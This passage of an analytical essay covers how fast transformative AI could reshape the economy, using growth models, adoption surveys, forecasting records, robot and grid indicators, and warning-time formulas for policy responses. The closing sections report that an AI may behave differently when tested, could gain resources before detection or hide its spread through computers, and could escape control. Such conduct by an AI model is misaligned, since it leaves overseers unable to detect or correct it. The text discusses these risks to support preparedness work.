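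Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating all of production, including the making of more machines, would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating only research might not be. Fixed natural resources would slow that growth. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that can't be expanded. Those inputs now include labour and receive about two-thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If only natural resources were fixed, and they received 5 percent of income, the same progress would give growth of 20 percent.

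### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output growing by 30 percent or more in a year. They review nine reasons why AI able to do most or all human work might not cause it, and judge how likely each is to prevent it.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The gains are huge, and cheaper training makes rules harder to enforce | 10–33% |
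| Scarce land, energy or capital | Use of land and energy could grow at least a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Some tasks take far longer to automate | 30 to 40 years looks like the longest plausible delay, and the last tasks add most | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or misaligned to use | This amounts to leaving some tasks human | 10–33% |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | 10–33% |
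| Research gets harder | More AI workers raise output even without research | 1–10% |
| People prefer human services | The share of such services is probably too small | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | They are still far away | 1–10% |

Suppose each of the first five objections had a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth and each of the last four a 5 percent chance. If they were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century, given AGI, higher than that, at about even, because the objections tend to hold or fail together. Several depend on a low σ, and an AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others.

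Their verdicts are judgements rather than measurements, and they admit that they extend growth models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The third objection seems stronger than they allow if the hard tasks are physical. Its strength then depends on how long good robots take to develop, which their review doesn't settle.

### More machines or better lives

Part of the dispute is about what to count. In the two-task economy at σ = 0.5, with nobody changing jobs, the amount of data analysis rises a thousandfold while total output doubles. Binder counts steel, electricity and machines, which correspond to the data analysis, while Jones and Tonetti count GDP, which corresponds to total output. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but argues that factories can still multiply.

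Trammell and Korinek describe a case where the two measures keep diverging. If machines can build machines without people, the number of machines can grow explosively. But if the goods and services that people consume still need human labour, and machines substitute for it poorly, consumption grows only as fast as that labour improves. Such an economy could build an enormous army while its citizens were little better off. The number of machines is therefore a better guide to military power, while living standards call for something closer to GDP.

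How quickly AI's benefits arrive isn't enough to estimate its danger. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links, the tasks AI can't do, slow its benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. The tasks it can't do would limit its contribution to growth but offer much less protection against such an attack.

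### Why adoption might take decades

Even when AI can do a task, firms may not use it for years. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because it is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products from them, deciding to adopt those products, and the products' spread through society. Each stage can only go so fast, so the economy can change gradually even if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

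Electricity is a historical example of a slow transition. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who only installed electric motors gained little. To gain more, they had to rearrange the whole factory around the production line, change how they hired and trained workers, and find out by experiment what worked.

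Where mistakes could cause serious harm, the need for safety slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by causing crashes. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, and an AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

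In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but a survey it cites found that 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the users that matter most. It also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so the long wait for self-driving cars may show only that their AIs needed far more practice than people do.

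The doctors' example is weaker than it looks, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion requires no change to the hospital, whereas the gains from electricity came only after factories had changed. But AGI, unlike a motor, could plan the reorganisation and train the staff itself. Binder expects it to spread more like skilled workers arriving in a country than like cars or trains. That seems right for office work, but in factories someone still has to move the machines, and even the AI Futures Project concedes that there are more barriers there.

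Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which outcome we are forecasting. How soon average productivity doubles depends on the typical firm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that change could take decades is reasonable for that forecast. But one army or AI company could gain a decisive advantage by adopting AI early, even if most others adopt it slowly.

### What firms reported in 2026

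The most representative figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead, so later figures can't be compared with earlier ones. On the new question, use rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance it was 27.6 percent, though much of that use could be paperwork rather than treatment.

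Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the October data that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer.

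Other surveys give much higher numbers because they cover different groups. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of them. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Among American businesses whose payments the financial company Ramp can see, 55.9 percent paid for AI in September. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), apparently using the same data, refers to more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad.

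Firms report little effect from using AI so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. In the Census survey, 95.7 percent of firms reported no effect on employment.

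New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If AI adoption followed a standard (logistic) curve through the two Census figures on the new question, half of all firms would use AI by around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in 2033. A curve fitted to two points is very uncertain, but firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. About 9 percent said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June matched those plans.

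The curve shows when firms will use AI for something, but not when they will have reorganised around it. The small effects so far don't prove that firms are slow, because today's AI still can't do many of their tasks. The figures best support a delay of several years for ordinary firms, but they are weak evidence of how quickly the same firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job.

### Licences, permits and refusal

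The law can require a human to do a task even when a machine could do it. Courts can require a human lawyer, and hospitals can require a doctor to check every diagnosis. Each such rule adds to f, the share of tasks that humans still do. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that governments could restrict very large training runs, or use copyright law to limit the data AI companies can train on.

Planning rules can stop construction altogether. In 2015 the British government tightened the rules for onshore wind farms in England, and developers built almost none there until a new government reversed the change in 2024. They kept building in Scotland, where the rules were different. Binder expects robot factories to move in the same way. If one American state bans them, they will go to another. If the United States refuses them and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base.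 Even if both refuse, they will have to stop every other country from building them too.

The arithmetic supports Binder's view if the countries that keep building robots can get the equipment. Suppose countries with 99 percent of the world's robots stop building them, and those with the other 1 percent keep doubling their stock every 1.2 years. That stock would reach the original world total after 6.6 doublings, so near-universal refusal would delay the outcome by only about eight years.

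But the holdouts might not get the equipment. Training advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide and which few companies can make. Controls on chips weaken as algorithms improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a training run that needs a thousand times more computing than anyone could hide now could be hidden in about 7 to 13 years.

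Attempts to restrict or refuse technology have sometimes failed and sometimes worked. From the 1780s Britain banned exports of industrial machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Japan's rulers shut out nearly all European trade from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. Public opposition to nuclear power led Germany to close its last reactors in 2023. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today.

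So restraint can last for decades, even under competition. But it held most easily where the refuser gave up little. Germany could buy other energy, and a country that forgoes human cloning gives up no military advantage. Japan gave up much more, and its policy lasted only until a stronger power objected. Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI because they offer a large military advantage, and restraint slowed their spread without stopping it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to follow that pattern. They know of no technology that could raise output tenfold and that governments blocked for decades, but few such technologies have ever existed.

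### Entering the brakes in an estimate

A brake can delay the start of growth, lower the growth rate, or set a ceiling. The table applies each kind to the estimate, based on input-output data, that the number of robots would grow from 100,000 to a billion in 16 years, doubling every 1.2 years. The sizes of the brakes are illustrative.

| Brake | How to enter it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms wait four years before investing | Delay | 20 years |
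| Countries with 99 percent of robots refuse | Delay of eight years | 24 years |
| All new equipment and buildings wait a year for a permit | Lower growth rate, with a doubling every 1.7 years | 23 years |
| The law requires one licensed supervisor for every ten robots, and there are ten million supervisors | Ceiling | Growth stalls at 100 million robots after 12 years |

A one-year wait before the whole process starts delays the outcome by one year. The same wait for every new machine and factory delays it by almost seven years, because each generation of machines has to wait before it can build the next. This lowers the growth rate, which is calculated here by adding a year to the delay in the earlier formula for construction delays. So it is important to know whether a permit covers a whole programme or a single plant.

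When delays run at the same time, only the longest should count. If robots take three years to develop and a new law takes two, the wait is three years, as long as the two can proceed together.

Once growth reaches a ceiling, it continues only as fast as the ceiling rises. If the number of licensed supervisors grew by 10 percent a year, the last tenfold increase, from 100 million robots to a billion, would take another 24 years. Relaxing the rule to one supervisor for every hundred robots would remove that wait.

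## Checking an estimate against evidence

We can test an estimate of 16 years before the 16 years are over. Past forecasts show which mistakes people tend to make, and an estimate of growth implies figures for next year that we can check against what happens.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

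Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

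Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one.

Forecasters did better on other scorecards. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated scores on a hacking benchmark by 20 points. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast takeoff, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put actual progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that to 75. But the scenario underestimated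 revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Nearly all of this record concerns what AI can do and what people pay for it. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The record is therefore a reason to expect the supply of cognitive work to grow sooner than most people predict, but hardly to expect factories to be built faster.

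In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the subject experts predicted 0.60 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Two climate technologies are a small sample, and both depend heavily on subsidies. Still, anyone who underestimated AI and responds by shortening their estimates for every physical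 step as well could end up overestimating how fast physical technology advances.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little reason to trust someone's view of takeoff.

Even predictions for a single year often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own, with 33 (48 percent) correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. An estimate of AI's impact combines several such judgements, which is a good reason to give a range. If it needed four independent inputs, each with a 48 percent chance of being right, all four would be right about one time in twenty.

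### Engineering forecasts

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the rocket can gain a speed of

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ its mass with empty ones. A low orbit requires about 8 kilometres a second. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so, ignoring air resistance and gravity, the full rocket must weigh about six times as much as the empty one. With black powder, at roughly 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh about 3,000 times as much.

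Epoch AI pairs this example with Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. Clarke was right about the design but wrong about the date. He suggested in 1945 that such satellites were perhaps half a century away, but the first one arrived about 19 years later.

Epoch AI chose these cases because they succeeded, but other technologies have failed to arrive when predicted. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant supplies a power grid. Drexler told *Wired* in 1995 that he expected the first molecular assembler in 2015, and nobody has built one. Neither forecast broke any known law of physics, and the Sun already runs on fusion, but the forecasters couldn't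 calculate how many designs would fail first. When an estimate relies on a technology that exists only on paper, it helps to check how many failed attempts the schedule allows for, because a date that allows for none is a lower bound.

### Robots in factories

Suppose 100,000 fully capable robots are at work. After two years there will be 1.6 million if they double every six months, about 320,000 if they double every 1.2 years, and fewer than 190,000 if they double every 2.2 years. These totals are far enough apart that even a count that was wrong by a fifth would be enough to distinguish between the estimates.

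Such robots don't exist yet, so today's figures are for simpler machines. The world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the stock doubles every eight years and would take about 60 years to reach a billion. Forecasters struggle to make better predictions than this trend, and anyone who gives a much shorter time should be able to explain what will make growth speed up. To double the stock in two years, factories would have to install about 2.3 million robots in the first year, including replacements for old ones. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

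Sales of humanoids are growing much faster, from almost nothing. Unitree, the Chinese company that sells the most, sold 5,632 between 2023 and 2025, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that more than 5,500 of those sales came in 2025. Its founder was aiming for 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder expects up to 20,000 humanoid robot shipments this year* (2026). The company's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that revenue grew 49 percent in the first half of 2026. Falling prices explain some of the difference. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023, according to the website Live in the Future, to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in the first nine months of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million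 China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a growth model in which output grows by 30 percent a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. Unitree's robots are getting closer to that price, but they aren't general-purpose. The research firm SemiAnalysis says they have a reputation for being unreliable and of little use beyond entertainment and research. The cost per hour of useful work would be more informative than the purchase price. A $25,000 robot that works for 5,000 hours before it wears out costs $5 an hour, plus power and repairs. If it lasts 500 hours, it costs $50 an hour, more than the $30 an hour at which Binder valued its work.

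In the best-known factory test of 2026, a humanoid controlled by Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that it succeeded 96 percent of the time, but that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. If the robot picked one bracket a minute and the 96 percent applied to each pick, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, compared with about one every two shifts at 99.9 percent.

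Success also varied a lot between tasks. In Google's wider tests, reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93 percent of the time, took down a hanging mug 75 percent of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time. The previous model had never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan task. That is fast progress in ability, but a factory manager would want to see months of work at full speed, then a repeat order from a paying customer.

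### Construction and electricity

Construction times vary even more than robots' success rates. In 2024 the AI company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, by its own account. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. A forecast based on the data centre alone would badly underestimate how long it takes to get a chip plant running.

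Connecting a facility to the grid can take longer than building it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to selling electricity, compared with less than two years in 2008. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* listed grid connections as a limit on data centres, along with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. It found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power, so a useful measure is the total time from planning a data centre to running it.

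The agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use 1,000 in 2030, growth of about 16 percent a year. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase adds only about a third of a percent to the total each year. An industrial explosion would need total electricity use to grow much faster. In Binder's model, utilities first double in 2.4 to 4.3 years, so all electricity use, including that of mines, smelters and robot factories, grows by 17 to 33 percent a year.

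The table gives the latest figures and rough thresholds for shortening an estimate. The thresholds are judgements, and a reading should hold for at least two years before it counts for much.

| Quantity | Latest reading | Reading that would shorten an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the stock of industrial robots | 9 percent a year | Above 40 percent |
| Price of a humanoid | About $25,000, with little useful work | Below $10 per hour of factory work, including repairs |
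| Success in a working factory | 96 percent on one task | 99.9 percent on many tasks at line speed |
| Time to build a chip plant | About 3.5 years in Arizona | Below 18 months |
| Wait for a US grid connection | Nearly 5 years | Below 2 years |
| Growth in world electricity use | About 3 to 4 percent a year | Above 10 percent |
| US unemployment | 4.0 percent in November 2026 | A sharp rise while output also grows quickly |

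An estimate should get longer if factories that have tried humanoid robots don't order more, or if the robots keep improving in tests while the hours they work barely rise.

### What a calm economy shows

An estimate of how quickly AI could reshape the world assumes an AI with certain abilities, usually one that can do nearly all cognitive work. Until that AI exists, a calm economy is little evidence of what would follow its arrival. The economy does look calm so far. The official US jobs report for November 2026 showed 6,000 fewer jobs than the month before, a tiny change in a workforce of well over 100 million, and most firms still report no effect of AI on productivity.

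A calm economy may slightly favour the fast view. In the fast scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, 10 million AI researchers become 300 million within a year while daily life looks much as it did before. On the slower view, chips and robots drive the change, so people should notice more of it in advance. One such model starts when AI can do a tenth of economically important tasks, and GDP doubles within five years. Suppose the chance of a calm economy just before AGI is 95 percent on the fast view and 80 percent on the slow view. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of the fast view only to 54 percent.

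People who think AGI is far away also expect a calm economy. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* dismisses predictions of massive change in the next few years. Yet in its illustrative scenario, 10,000 robots on an asteroid double their numbers every year from 2055 and every six months from 2065. That is about as fast as the estimates for an industrial explosion on Earth, so the disagreement is mainly over when the explosion starts.

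The lack of dramatic economic change so far is evidence against the view that today's AI would already have transformed the economy. But a modest effect would take years to show up clearly in economic statistics. Growth in US output per hour averages about 2 percent and varies by roughly 1.5 points from year to year. If that variation is random, a lasting one-point increase in growth would take about nine years to stand out clearly, while growth of 20 percent a year would be obvious within months.

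AI revenue could give an earlier sign. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July was less than 0.1 percent of world output. 80,000 Hours reports that revenue at the leading companies has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the two companies' combined revenue would pass 1 percent of world output in less than two years. But revenue can grow that fast without new factories, so at first it would show demand for AI's work but nothing about robots.

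Slow economic change would be much stronger evidence against a fast estimate after AGI arrives than before. If robots could do the work and investors were paying for them, but the number of robots had grown only 10 percent in two years, an estimate that it would double every year would be hard to defend. A delayed permit or a missing part might explain the slow growth, but the estimate should then include that delay and when it will end.

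### Common errors and their signs

Some errors show up in an estimate's own numbers:

- Counting copies as serial speed. Multiply the number of copies by ten and leave their speed alone. If a single chain of reasoning that took four months now takes twelve days, the estimate has treated extra workers as faster ones.
- Treating a limiting rate as a starting rate. Divide the total time by the number of doublings. An estimate that gets from 100,000 robots to a billion in seven months has them doubling every 16 days from the start, although Tesla needed 168 days to build one factory in Shanghai.
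- Adding delays that overlap. If a data centre takes two years to build, its grid connection takes five and its chips take one, the sum is eight years. If all three can start together, the wait is five.
- Leaving out the slowest input. In research, the sign is a speed-up greater than Amdahl's law allows. For growth, compare each input with the total. If robots double every year and the supply of an essential part grows by 15 percent, after five years there are 32 times as many robots and only twice as many parts.
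- Reading capability as impact. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent in September 2026, while the stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025. If a new benchmark score by itself cuts years from the time needed to build factories, the estimate is missing the step that connects them.

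## Working out what each speed leaves time to do

Anyone with an estimate of the doubling time can work out how much time people would have to respond. This warning time runs from the first recognisable sign of rapid change to the point after which a response no longer works. Response time is how long an institution needs to notice the sign, decide and act. A response can succeed only if the response time is shorter than the warning time.

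Suppose people first notice an automated industrial sector when its output is a share f of existing industry's, and that they have to act before it reaches parity, when it is as large as existing industry. If the sector doubles in time T, then

warning time = T × log₂(1/f).

The sector needs 6.6 doublings to grow from 1 percent to parity. That takes over six years if it doubles every year, and about 15 weeks if it doubles every 16 days, as Binder's self-copying solar power system might. If it doubles every two days, it takes less than two weeks.

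Better monitoring helps much less when growth is fast. Spotting the sector at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent always adds 3.3 doublings to the time available, but those doublings last more than three years at the slowest of these speeds and only a week at the fastest.

The same formula shows how late a response can begin. If a response takes time R, people have to start it by the time the sector's share reaches 2^(−R/T). With yearly doublings, a response that takes a year can wait until the sector is half the size of existing industry. With 16-day doublings, it has to start when the sector is about one seven-millionth of that size. The same fraction of the world's 5 million industrial robots is less than one robot. In practice, people would have to finish such a response before the growth began.

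### What the calculation leaves out

An automated sector may become dangerous long before it matches existing industry, because it could put all its output into weapons while ordinary industry went on making cars and food. If it became dangerous at 5 percent of the size of existing industry, a warning at 1 percent would come only 2.3 doublings earlier, which is 2.3 years, 37 days or less than five days at the three speeds.

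The owners might also hide the growth, and if they did so until the sector reached 10 percent, half the warning time would be lost. Mines and smelters are hard to hide because they draw power, give off heat and fill roads with lorries. An AI that spread through existing computers would need neither, and software can spread quickly, as the Slammer worm did when it infected most of its targets in ten minutes.

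Official figures add a delay. Suppose a statistical agency publishes quarterly figures a month after each quarter ends. A sector that passes 1 percent in the middle of a quarter won't show up in them for about ten and a half weeks. The delay hardly matters if the sector doubles every year, but if it doubles every 16 days, less than five of the 15 weeks remain when the figures come out.

Growth may also speed up. Under Forethought's middle learning curve, in which the doubling time halves after every three doublings, a sector that starts out doubling every year goes from 1 percent to parity in 4.7 years instead of 6.6. But if people still control the factories, they can change the rules long after parity.

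### How long real responses take

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under both laws the time is counted from when the company learns of the incident, which may be well after it began, and reporting the incident doesn't by itself stop it.

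The table compares these deadlines with how long some other responses took, and shows how much an automated sector would grow in that time. "Off the scale" means more than about 15 doublings. After that many doublings, a sector that started at 1 percent of existing industry would need more energy than solar panels covering all the world's land could supply.

| Response | Time | Growth at one-year doublings | At 16 days | At two days |
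|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York | up to 72 hours | 0.6 percent | 14 percent | 2.8-fold |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, from introduction to law | 6 days | 1.1 percent | 30 percent | 8-fold |
| Incident report in California | up to 15 days | 2.9 percent | 1.9-fold | 180-fold |
| First COVID-19 vaccine approved in Britain, from publication of the virus's genome | nearly 11 months | 1.9-fold | off the scale | off the scale |
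| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 10-fold | off the scale | off the scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from first signatures to entry into force | 4.3 years | 20-fold | off the scale | off the scale |

Automatic responses are faster than anything in the table. When the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, American exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes similar circuit breakers for accidental loss of control of an AI. If the AI is working against people, the paper proposes relying on officials with authority to escalate. If people could never regain control, only earlier work to limit what an AI can attack would help.

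Most of the quick human responses relied on earlier work. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks, but they had been holding formal talks since 1958. Governments can also use existing bodies. Chatham House points out that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for states to agree a treaty.

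Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is the best guide to how long it takes to develop a new technical defence. The company settled on the design within days of seeing the virus's genome, then spent most of the following months on testing and manufacturing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. That would just fit into the 15 weeks' warning that 16-day doublings allow, provided the work started within the first week.

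The next table sorts responses by the speed of change. The warning times assume that people notice the sector when it reaches 1 percent. The entries are judgements based on the response times above.

| Speed of change | Doubling time | Warning time | Possible after the warning | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 2 days | 13 days | Automatic shutdowns, orders under existing powers, calls between leaders | Constant monitoring, working off switches, legal authority to use them, backup systems |
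| Months | 16 days | 15 weeks | Emergency laws, inspections by existing staff, a temporary pact between governments already in talks | Draft laws and agreements, trained inspectors, records of who owns chips and robots |
| Years | 1 year | 6.6 years | Ordinary laws, new agencies, new technical defences, perhaps a treaty | Reliable figures on automated production, enough control over it to enforce later rules |
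| Decades | 10 years | 66 years | Almost anything, including several failed attempts | Little beyond monitoring and avoiding steps that nobody can undo |

Each row also depends on the preparations in the rows below it. A government can't shut down the right data centres within days if it has no record of where they are.

### What a head start is worth

Rivals have to respond to each other as well as to the technology. If two countries follow the same growth path and one starts a time L earlier, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

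2^(L/T).

In Binder's example, a two-year head start with yearly doublings gives the leader four times the follower's production. A six-month lead at that speed gives the leader 1.4 times as much, but with 16-day doublings it gives about 2,700 times as much, roughly the ratio between the American economy and Malawi's. At the faster speed, the leader would also match existing industry eleven weeks before the follower reached 1 percent of it.

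If growth speeds up, a lead of the same length becomes more valuable. A country six months behind might accept being 1.4 times weaker, then see the gap grow a thousandfold as the doubling time fell to weeks, even though it was still only six months behind.

These numbers matter to an old dispute over whether the first to build a very capable AI could dominate everyone else. Bostrom called such a position a decisive strategic advantage and thought one project could more easily gain it in a fast takeoff, because the leader might complete its takeoff before anyone else began. Forethought similarly expects that the nation leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage if the industrial explosion is fast.

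The formula assumes that countries start with equal amounts of industry, but a larger country can make up for a late start. Having ten times the industry offsets a lead of 3.3 doublings. If industry doubles every year, that is more than three years, so a small country with a one-year lead would still be far behind a country ten times its size. With a doubling time of 16 days, the same advantage offsets a lead of only 53 days, and starting first would matter much more than industrial size.

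Spies and departing employees can also shorten a lead. If they cut it from six months to one, the 2,700-fold advantage at 16-day doublings would shrink to less than fourfold. Growth that fast would soon run into limits on energy and land. Once the leader's growth stalled, the follower would catch up within months unless the leader had used its advantage to stop the follower.

More output doesn't guarantee victory either. A country with a few submarines carrying nuclear missiles could destroy a rival's cities even if the rival produced thousands of times as much. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not dominate the world, but it had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and its leaders chose not to attack the Soviet Union, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems. A country with 2,700 times its rival's output might find a way to track submarines or shoot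 down missiles, though nobody knows how long that would take.

A lead of a few months probably wouldn't be decisive with yearly doublings, but it could be with doublings every few weeks. In that case, a follower that understood this would have a reason to attack while it still could.

### Who would notice and who would decide

Emergency plans for AI mostly concern loss of control, in which an AI acts on its own and people can't adequately restrain it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. An AI may behave differently when tested, and once a company releases a model for anyone to download, people can change it and run it unmonitored. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control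 of enough resources before anyone detects it.

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, building ways to cut it off quickly, and running drills. They also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit security holes often. They apply the term "super intelligence" to today's AI agents, using it much more loosely than Bostrom does.

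They define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's rules and that nobody told the AI to take. An action doesn't count if a hacker caused it by slipping the agent hidden instructions. The distinction makes sense in an investigation afterwards, but on the first day the damage might look the same in both cases, and defenders would have to act before they knew which kind of event it was.

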